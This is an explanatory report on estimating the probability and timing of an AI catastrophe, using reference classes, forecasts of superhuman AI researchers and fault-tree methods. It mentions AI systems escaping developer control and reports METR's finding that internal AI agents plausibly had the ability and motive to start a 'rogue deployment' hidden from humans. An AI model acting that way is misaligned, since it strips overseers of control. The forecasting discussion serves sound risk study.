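AI is a new technology, and Steinhardt points out that none of the many technologies in history has caused a catastrophe that killed 1% of humanity. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way to turn such a clean record into a probability. Suppose that every new technology has the same unknown chance p of causing a catastrophe, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 seem equally plausible at the start. After n harmless technologies, each value of p keeps a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, the chance that it would have produced that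 record. The average of p under these weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, is

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives the next technology an 8% chance of catastrophe after 10 harmless ones, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000.

The value of n depends on which inventions an analyst includes and how they are grouped. Steam power could count as one technology or as a dozen kinds of engine. An analyst could include inventions that nobody feared, such as the zip fastener, or only those that looked dangerous when they were new. Freitas-Groff went through a Wikipedia timeline of inventions and kept those for which he could imagine a story ending in something like extinction. His results imply about 81 such inventions if each is counted separately, but only 9 if they are grouped into distinct categories.

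He also tried assuming that values of p near 0 and 1 are more plausible than those in the middle, which changes the formula to 1/(2n + 2). That gives 0.6% for 81 inventions and 5% for 9 categories, while Laplace's formula gives 1.2% and 9%. The same history therefore gives estimates that differ by up to a factor of 15. Freitas-Groff thinks these estimates are probably too high, because the method starts at even odds and leaves out everything else people know about human survival.

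The fact that humans have never died out is weaker evidence than some sceptics suggest when they argue that estimates of extinction risk should start from zero. If each of the 9 categories had carried a 40% chance of extinction, there would still be a 1% chance that none of them caused it. With 81 separate inventions, the same 1% threshold rules out only risks above about 5.5% each.

Even the figure of zero depends on how an analyst attributes deaths to causes. Steinhardt lists the dead of the two world wars under war rather than under artillery or aircraft. He notes that disease killed most of the people who died in the European colonisation of the Americas, but ships carried the diseases there.

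### Earlier warnings

Most inventions arrive without predictions of disaster, so perhaps AI should be compared with the smaller set of things that experts have warned about. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined the claim, often made by critics of regulation, that such warnings usually prove false. Of 88 cases that critics had cited as needless scares, only four were false alarms, which Irish Environment lists as US swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. According to Dialogue Earth, about a third of the cases had evidence of a real risk, and in another third the science remained unsettled. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation and measures that replaced one risk with another.

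A third of the warnings on a list of supposed false alarms had substance. But the list cannot give a base rate, because it includes only warnings that somebody later chose to attack and omits those that people forgot. The agency's own collections have the opposite bias, since most of their cases are early warnings that governments ignored.

The warnings also concerned much smaller harms. People feared, for example, that the sweetener saccharin might cause cancer. Such a warning can prove right without anything close to 800 million deaths, so the one-in-three figure shows only that officials should not dismiss warnings because earlier ones sounded alarmist.

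### Industrial accidents

If an AI catastrophe would be an accident, the department could compare AI with chemical plants, dams and reactors. The gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984, often described as the worst industrial accident in history, killed several thousand people within days. Even if the final toll was 20,000, as some estimates suggest, an accident that killed 10% of humanity would be about 40,000 times as deadly. This comparison makes the chance of an AI catastrophe look negligible.

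Steinhardt argues that something can do global harm only if it starts out on a global scale or can reach one, which suggests why accidents stay small. A chemical plant meets neither condition, because it holds a fixed amount of poison in one place. Software can run in thousands of places at once, so the limit on the harm at Bhopal may not apply to AI.

Accidents that involve AI are a closer match, but there are too few. Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and fewer than ten on a stricter reading. He fitted several curves to the death tolls and extended them to 8 billion deaths. Some gave a probability of zero for an accident that large, and one gave about 1 in 10,000 a year. None passed a statistical test of fit, and he warns readers to treat them with great scepticism.

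A much larger record would not solve the problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal takes a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls follow a clear power law. Extending the curve to the death of everyone on Earth gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction through terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude in death toll and the extension covers seven more, and the curve's exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, that variation alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. A curve fitted to deaths caused by AI would describe today's AI rather than the systems that people worry about.

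### The arrival of a more capable species

Many people who fear AI instead have in mind what happened to other animals when humans arrived. Steinhardt writes that about 34% of all mammals went extinct between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, when the normal rate would have removed about 4%. But the 34% covers only species that weighed at least 10 kg, of which 168 out of 493 disappeared. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) counted mammals of every size and found that 351 out of 6,065 species, or about 6%, had died out in the past 126,000 years. Among mammals heavier than a tonne, 79% disappeared. The extinction rate used for comparison therefore depends on which mammals the analyst thinks humans resemble. By weight, humans belong with mammals of 50 to 150 kg, which lost 36% of their species, but humans are more numerous and widespread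 than mammoths or giant sloths ever were.

Scientists have long argued over whether humans or a changing climate caused these losses. Andermann and colleagues tested how well each explained their timing. A model based only on human population size matched the record with 96% accuracy. One based on global temperature reached 64%, statistically no better than a model with a constant extinction rate. The review that Steinhardt relied on also identified humans as the main cause, but gave climate a larger secondary role.

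The losses were very uneven. Africa south of the Sahara lost about 5% of its larger mammal species, while Australia and its neighbouring islands lost 67%. The usual explanation is that African animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors and had learned to avoid them. If something similar holds for AI, its sudden arrival would endanger people more than a gradual one that gave them time to build defences.

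Humans are also an unusual case, because they are the only one of the eight living species of great ape to have wiped out large numbers of other species. Half of all species of very large animals vanished after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff therefore divides that half by eight, which gives about 6% per species of great ape. If he counts all 450 species of primate, the figure falls to 0.1%. As with choosing n for inventions, the result depends on how many harmless cases are included.

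The comparison also depends on how long the losses took. A 34% loss over 40,000 years is an annual risk of about 0.001% for each species, or 0.005% over the department's five years. The comparison therefore points to a near-term danger only if AI would act far faster than Stone Age hunters did. Freitas-Groff believes it would, and he rescales the historical periods by the speed of computation. After that adjustment, his average for the class is a 6.7% chance of human extinction in the first 50 years of superhuman AI.

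He adds another class, other things that might wipe out humanity, such as asteroids, exploding stars, pandemics and nuclear war. Their probabilities average only 0.005% over 50 years. The table lists the comparisons. Its figures show how much the estimate depends on the choice of class, but an analyst cannot simply average them because they measure different events.

| Comparison | Record | Figure | What the figure measures |
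|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening inventions, counted singly | None of about 81 caused extinction | 0.6–1.2% | Extinction, per invention |
| The same inventions in categories | None of about 9 caused extinction | 5–9% | Extinction, per category |
| Warnings that critics called false | About 30 of 88 pointed to a real risk | About 33% | Some real harm, far below a catastrophe |
| Accidents involving AI | A few dozen fatal incidents at most | 0.07% | Extinction within 50 years |
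| Humans and larger mammals | 168 of 493 species lost | 34% | Loss of a species over tens of thousands of years |
| Humans and all mammals | 351 of 6,065 species lost | 6% | Loss of a species over 126,000 years |
| Other extinction threats | Asteroids, pandemics and others | 0.005% | Extinction within 50 years |

### Comparing properties instead of categories

*Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* avoids having to choose a category. Steinhardt accepts that being a technology does little to make something dangerous, since so many technologies have been harmless. He looks instead for what the causes of mass deaths and extinctions had in common. Apart from natural events that were huge from the start, such as changes in climate, he finds two main kinds of cause. One is living things that copy themselves and are well adapted to spread among victims with no defences, such as new pathogens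 and invasive predators. The other is groups of people who coordinate to take land, resources or power.

An AI program can copy itself, and developers can train it quickly on new data, so it could adapt faster than people can respond. Steinhardt also expects AI systems to coordinate better than humans, who evolved to cooperate in groups of about 150. He adds that AI could cause unrest by putting people out of work. He weighs these concerns against the clean record of earlier technologies and the chance that AI will help prevent famines or make countries richer and more stable. He gives the reassuring points less weight because they apply to many technologies, while almost none can copy themselves, adapt and coordinate.

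Comparing AI with things that share its properties is more informative than asking whether it is "a technology", but it does not remove the problem. Steinhardt himself explains that most predators and pathogens never wipe out a species. Prey evolve defences, a predator that kills too many of them runs out of food, and a very deadly pathogen runs out of hosts. Computer worms also copy themselves across the world, and none has killed 1% of humanity. To get a probability from shared properties, an analyst would need to know what proportion of things that copy themselves, adapt and coordinate have caused a catastrophe, and nobody has counted them.

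His account of extinction suggests watching how far AI systems depend on people, because a new species is most dangerous when it does not need its victims in order to reproduce. AI systems still need people to make chips, generate electricity and repair data centres, so one that killed most of humanity would soon stop working. That protection would weaken as robots took over such work, and it would do little against a person who used AI to start a pandemic.

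From past disasters, Steinhardt estimated a 5% chance of a catastrophe over 25 years, and he expects AI to add 10 percentage points. Spread evenly, those 10 points are an annual risk of about 0.4%, which is twice the historical rate from all causes, and a risk of about 2% over a five-year plan.

Steinhardt did not derive the 10 points there but promised to justify them in his next post. The nearest thing to a justification is in an earlier essay, *GPT 2030 and catastrophic drives*, which describes four ways a highly capable future system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, he put the probability that "something like it" is possible at 3% to 20%. He stressed that this is not the chance that it happens, since a system would also have to attempt it and succeed. If the four were independent, the chance that at least one is possible would be between 11% and 59%. An added risk of 10 points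 is compatible with those figures, but deriving it would also require estimates of the chances of attempt and success, which the essay does not give. The 10-point figure is best read as the personal judgement of a well-informed researcher.

### The argument that no class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these comparisons can support a numerical estimate. They concede that no event has a single correct reference class and that uniqueness is a matter of degree. But they argue that an estimate from past cases is only as good as the resemblance between the process behind those cases and the process behind the event being predicted. With coin tosses, the two processes are the same. With asteroids, astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics connects the small ones to the large. The risk from AI depends mainly on whether anyone can build a superintelligent system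 and whether people would lose control of it. The extinction of the mammoth, the industrial revolution and gas leaks have no bearing on either question.

The argument is hard to answer with more data. A car insurer who collects more records gets a better estimate, but if palaeontologists dated every extinction perfectly, the 34% would become more precise without becoming more relevant to AI. Reporters still face the same difficulty. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds, although people in the industry keep offering them.

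Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies the accuracy of political forecasts, has shown how to handle events that look unique. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever left. Tetlock placed the event in a broad class, failed negotiations, and then in two successively narrower ones, countries that withdraw from international agreements and forced currency conversions. An analyst could nest AI in the same way, starting with new technologies, then narrowing to those that spread by themselves, and then to those that also pursue goals. But history contains many forced currency conversions with known outcomes, while the narrowest class for AI contains little besides AI. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that even Tetlock's hardest cases are far less unusual than extinction caused by AI.

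Forecasters also reply that governments already reason about dangers without a good reference class. James Acton, a specialist in nuclear policy, compared forecasting the use of a nuclear weapon today to predicting a modern US presidential election from the results before 1804. He still considers it worth doing because it makes people ask which events would raise the risk and by how much. Numbers also show how forecasters change their minds. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while newspapers were still printing confident predictions in both directions. Russia invaded on February 24. This is a good case for stating numbers and revising them, but weaker evidence that numbers about AI are accurate. The Ukraine question was settled within weeks, and Narayanan and Kapoor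 doubt that anyone can test a forecaster's skill at predicting rare events.

If a department leaves AI out of its plan because nobody can measure the risk, it spends the same amount as it would if the risk were zero. Calling the risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one than a number. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of possible risks, but somebody still has to estimate how wide that range is, and reference classes are one of the few ways to do so.

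### Using several classes at once

Critics of the method complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side serves the class that suits it and the argument goes nowhere. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are plainly better than others, and that laying them side by side shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low number. To do this, an analyst can give each class a weight, w, for how likely it is to be the right comparison, and add up the results:

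P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … , where the weights sum to 1

Four of Freitas-Groff's averages estimate the chance of human extinction in the first 50 years of superhuman AI. They are 6.7% based on more capable species, 3.9% based on earlier inventions, 0.07% based on AI accidents and 0.005% based on other extinction threats. With equal weights, P is 2.7%, of which the species comparison contributes 1.7 points. To get P below 0.1%, someone must give the species comparison a weight of less than 1.5%, even after discarding the inventions. Few people can be that sure the species comparison is irrelevant, though Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the 6.7% was never a sound figure.

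The method of averaging matters almost as much as the weights. A geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four figures, gives 0.3%. Freitas-Groff, using his own weights and a fifth class based on faulty products, gets 3.75% from an ordinary average and 0.03% from a geometric one. The ordinary average is right if one of the classes is correct and the analyst does not know which. A geometric mean suits repeated rough measurements of a single quantity, and one tiny estimate can pull it far down.

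All of these figures assume that superhuman AI already exists, so the department must also ask how likely it is to arrive within the plan's timeframe. The figures also leave out disasters that kill 10% of humanity without killing everyone, and futures in which people survive without power. To study this second case, Freitas-Groff looked at how much land and wealth humans, governments and companies have come to control. He estimated that AI would gain control of 16% to 26% of human resources on average, far more than his estimate of extinction risk would suggest.

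The department's analysts should therefore record which classes they used, the weight they gave each, how they averaged the results, and the full range from 0.005% to 6.7%. A minister who rejects the comparison with extinct mammals can then remove it and see the equally weighted average fall from 2.7% to 1.3%.

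## Estimating how soon dangerous AI could arrive

To turn a comparison such as the one with extinct mammals into a probability for a five-year plan, the department has to estimate when AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe will first exist. If that moment is the "arrival" and T is the last year of the plan, then

P(catastrophe by T) = Σ P(arrival in year t) × P(catastrophe given arrival) × P(it follows by T)

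The sum runs over every year t up to T. The last factor allows for delay, because a catastrophe might come several years after the systems that make it possible.

Suppose the plan covers 2027 to 2031 and two advisers agree that the arrival of dangerous AI brings a 5% chance of catastrophe, which, if it comes, is equally likely in the year of arrival and in each of the next four. They disagree only about the arrival date. One adviser's probability curve is centred on 2028, while the other's is centred on 2060 and gives a 0.5% chance of arrival in each year of the plan.

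| Year | Chance of arrival, 2028 curve | Chance of arrival, 2060 curve | Chance that the catastrophe follows by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 0.5% | 100% |
| 2028 | 35% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 2029 | 20% | 0.5% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 0.5% | 40% |
| 2031 | 5% | 0.5% | 20% |

Multiplying across each row, adding the results and taking 5% of the total gives 3.25% for the 2028 curve and 0.075% for the 2060 curve. The first figure scores 3 on the Cabinet Office's likelihood scale and the second scores 1. The advisers' estimates for the plan differ by a factor of 43. The delay between arrival and catastrophe matters much less than the arrival date. If the catastrophe always came in the year of arrival, the two figures would rise only to 4.5% and 0.125%.

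The formula treats arrival as a single date, although a model that can help design a pathogen may exist years before one that can escape its developers' control. It also uses the same 5% for both curves, even though developers who have until 2060 might use the time to make their systems safer.

### Starting from the history of research

One way to draw an arrival curve is to consider only how long people have been trying to build AI, not how the research is going. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains that the method treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The field began at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2020 there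 had been 64 failed trials.

Laplace's rule, with its even odds at the start, is far too optimistic for a new field with such an ambitious goal, so Davidson's method allows a lower starting point. If the chance in the first year was 1 in N, then after n failed years the chance of success within the next k years is

k / (N − 1 + n + k)

With N = 300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. With N = 100 it is 8.9%, and with Laplace's N = 2 it is 20%. *Report on semi-informative priors* (Davidson, 2021) also counts trials in researcher-years and in computing power. Both had grown quickly, so recent years counted for more and the estimate rose. The report gives a central estimate of about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

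Eight per cent over those years is about 0.5% a year, so a department that followed Davidson in 2021 would have used something like the 2060 curve. The method's weakness is that it counts every year without AGI as a failure, even a year in which AI comes close. By the end of 2026 the simple version with N = 300 includes six more failures, and its estimate for the remaining ten years to 2036 has fallen to 2.6%. AI made enormous progress in those six years, so the prior is now useful mainly as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about the field.

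### Extrapolating what AI can do

Other methods measure progress directly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an agent completes half the time. A stricter version requires success 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%.

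Time horizons have grown exponentially. If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, it will be H₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months. To get a date from this, a forecaster has to decide what horizon is long enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the automated coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

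A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 10.7 doublings from 1 hour 10 minutes. Starting in February 2026, those doublings would take until January 2031 at 5.5 months each, or until September 2029 at 4 months each. Requiring three working years instead of one adds only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate. Kokotajlo's median was earlier, in mid-2028, because the group's model allows the doublings to speed up.

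The slope therefore matters more than the latest measurement, as *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* also advises policymakers. Whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours changes the date by less than two months. But the slope is hard to measure too. The margins of error have widened as models have improved, and in spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper edge of the range that METR's tasks could measure, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The evidence that progress has sped up in general is better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to older results on four measures and checked which best predicted later results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

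A deeper difficulty is that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In their simplest model, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

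Nobody knows present uplift precisely. In METR's first trial, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. A second trial found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR (2026) considers the result unreliable and probably too low, partly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 times in April 2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues disagreed. With the other two inputs unchanged, the forecast date for the automated coder is May 2029 if present uplift is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the disagreement over uplift unusually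 tractable, because better data would change people's forecasts.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The data that changed many forecasts came in November 2026. METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into a single score. The score had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

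According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Other analyses of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

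The evidence that AI caused the acceleration is weaker than the evidence that it occurred. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. The public data alone are less persuasive, since the case for acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

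Doubling the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger effect on researchers, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. If the two contribute equally, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

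Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because the easiest discoveries come first, Cotra suggests that the true figure may now be about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report 12. If AI's help keeps growing as the models improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The agreement with staff reports is encouraging, but the equal weights are an assumption, and if experiments matter more, the same speedup would require even more labour.

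### The forecast for 2027

Days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) issued a new forecast for the AI Futures Project, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimate that AI alone has sped progress up to 1.7 times its former rate. METR's figures give almost the same number, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as one that would let a company do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

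They reached the 2027 date by several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's judgement about what to research keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| AI keeps taking over more of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the capability index brings a growing speed-up | July or December 2027 |
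| Tom Davidson's toy model of self-improving AI software | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Davidson's new estimate is very different from his 2021 one because his model now starts from what AI can already do. The estimate also depends on AI being able to keep improving its own software fast enough without a matching increase in hardware.

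The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on data from Anthropic and an error in those data would shift them together. The full model had also failed an important test. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Either progress was faster than the model predicted or METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high. Lifland and colleagues think the first is more likely but have not established where the model went wrong. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

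Using the forecast in the arrival formula would make the near-term risk substantial. If expert-beating AI is dangerous AI, the chance that it arrives in 2027 alone is 35–65%, compared with 20% on the 2028 curve. With the same 5% conditional risk and the same delays, arrivals in that year would contribute between 1.75 and 3.25 percentage points to the probability over the plan. But the department can't assume that AI becomes dangerous when it beats experts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, even though METR thought the models might already have passed an early warning threshold for automated research.

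### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. The scenario that made it well known, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, depicted AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario's authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. They then pushed their dates back. At the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. In April they brought these forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030, and in August they moved them forward again. The August forecasts show the whole of each curve:

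| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland differ by forty years in the last column. The difference hardly matters for a plan that ends in 2031, because all three put the chance of an automated coder by then above 50%, but it would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to fund a defence that takes decades to build.

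Revising forecasts often is good when new evidence comes in, and the group also checks its old predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and they later revised this to 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The overall estimate depends on how the results are combined. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. Because the graph in the original forecast contained an error, progress on time horizons was either slightly ahead of the prediction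 or a third behind it.

In February they found AI's contribution to research well behind schedule. By November, if METR is right, it was five months ahead. Exponential growth can produce such a rapid reversal, but the reversal also shows how hard AI's contribution is to measure. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also changed his mind and now expects superintelligence by 2030, although Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many sceptics remain.

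### The case for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject numerical estimates of extinction risk, also doubt that capable AI will change the world quickly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. It separates three stages that forecasts tend to merge. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, illustrates them with law firms: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Each stage has its own speed. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and the need to reorganise work can delay diffusion by decades, however good the model is.

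Narayanan and Kapoor argue that test scores track progress in invention but are poor predictors of economic impact. This argument applies to Anthropic's index, which is made of test scores, and also to METR's evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan describes a big gap between models and useful products. He and Kapoor have since worked with colleagues on measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

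*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also warns against changing one's mind with each piece of news. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, and some readers then came to see AI as normal technology. The guide told them they might have misunderstood that view, since a single product should not decide the question. The same caution applies to forecasters who moved their dates after a single report. But METR's assessment covers a year of progress and many models, including unreleased ones, so it deserves more weight than one product launch.

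Businesses have taken up AI for programming very quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* treats revenue as the best benchmark because companies are unlikely to keep paying for something useless. But revenue doesn't measure which decisions companies hand over to AI, and they still hesitate to trust it with important work that it appears able to do. Programmers can test code before they use it, while a hospital or a power grid has much less room for error. Fast sales of coding tools therefore refute the general claim that adoption is always slow, but not the narrower claim that it is slow in dangerous settings.

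The argument fails for harms that do not depend on wide adoption. A single group could use a capable model to design a pathogen before hospitals had decided whether to buy it. Loss of control could begin inside the company that built the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. AI research also depends very little on wide adoption, because the company that invents a better model can use it immediately.

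Narayanan and Kapoor would resist part of this reply because they do not think it is useful to understand AI as an agent that shapes its own future. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises their view. If they are right, loss of control becomes less likely, but deliberate misuse remains a risk. They therefore disagree with the forecasters about the conditional risk as well as the speed of adoption.

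In the formula, slow adoption lengthens the delay between arrival and catastrophe for only some dangers. Suppose that half of the 5% risk comes from dangers that need wide adoption, such as the failure of a power grid run by AI, and that this adoption takes decades. That half then adds almost nothing to the risk before 2032. On the 2028 curve, the risk over the plan falls from 3.25% to about 1.6%, which is still more than twenty times the risk on the 2060 curve without any reduction for slow adoption.

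### Weighing the arrival curves

The department does not have to choose one curve. It can weight the two as it would weight reference classes, with w for the 2028 curve:

P = w × 3.25% + (1 − w) × 0.075%

If the 2028 curve gets a weight of only 10%, P is 0.39%, and that curve accounts for more than four-fifths of it. Averaging the two dates instead would put arrival in the 2050s and hide nearly all of the near-term risk.

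The forecasts behind the early dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so the department should reduce the weight on those dates by the chance that someone does. Even a fairly small weight is enough to matter. To keep P below 0.2%, the limit for the lowest Cabinet Office score, a minister with these inputs must be more than 96% sure of the 2060 curve, or about 90% sure if half of the danger needs decades of adoption.

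## Building a probability from a chain of causes

The arrival formula needs the chance that dangerous AI, once it exists, causes a catastrophe. So far the two advisers have simply agreed on 5%. When an accident has never happened, engineers estimate its chance by breaking it down into smaller failures, many of which have happened. They then estimate the chance of each failure and combine the results.

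Analysts use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. If several failures must all happen, analysts multiply their probabilities. If any one would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

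Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe leaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and each of two backup pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. The core melts only if the pipe leaks and both pumps fail, so the chance per year is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

This assumes that the pumps fail independently. If they share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. The core then melts about once in 900,000 years, about eleven times as often as an estimate that overlooked the shared supply would suggest. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single shared fault a common-cause failure.

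### A test case: the 1975 reactor study

Bell Labs created fault trees in 1962 for the US missile programme. The historian Thomas Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that earlier estimates of reactor accidents had been inconsistent. One contractor concluded that a major accident could happen as often as once in 500 years of operation, while another estimate was as low as once in 10 million billion years. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion, but experts in three countries put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

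The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was the first full-scale use of the method on a power plant. By then, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melting. That record rules out only melt rates above about 1 in 70 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's team used failure rates for pumps, pipes, valves and operators to estimate a rate far below that limit, about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

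According to Wellock, regulators had long assumed a chance of one in a million, and the draft figure of 1 in 17,000 surprised even Rasmussen. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause, and much less from the huge pipe breaks that dominated safety planning.

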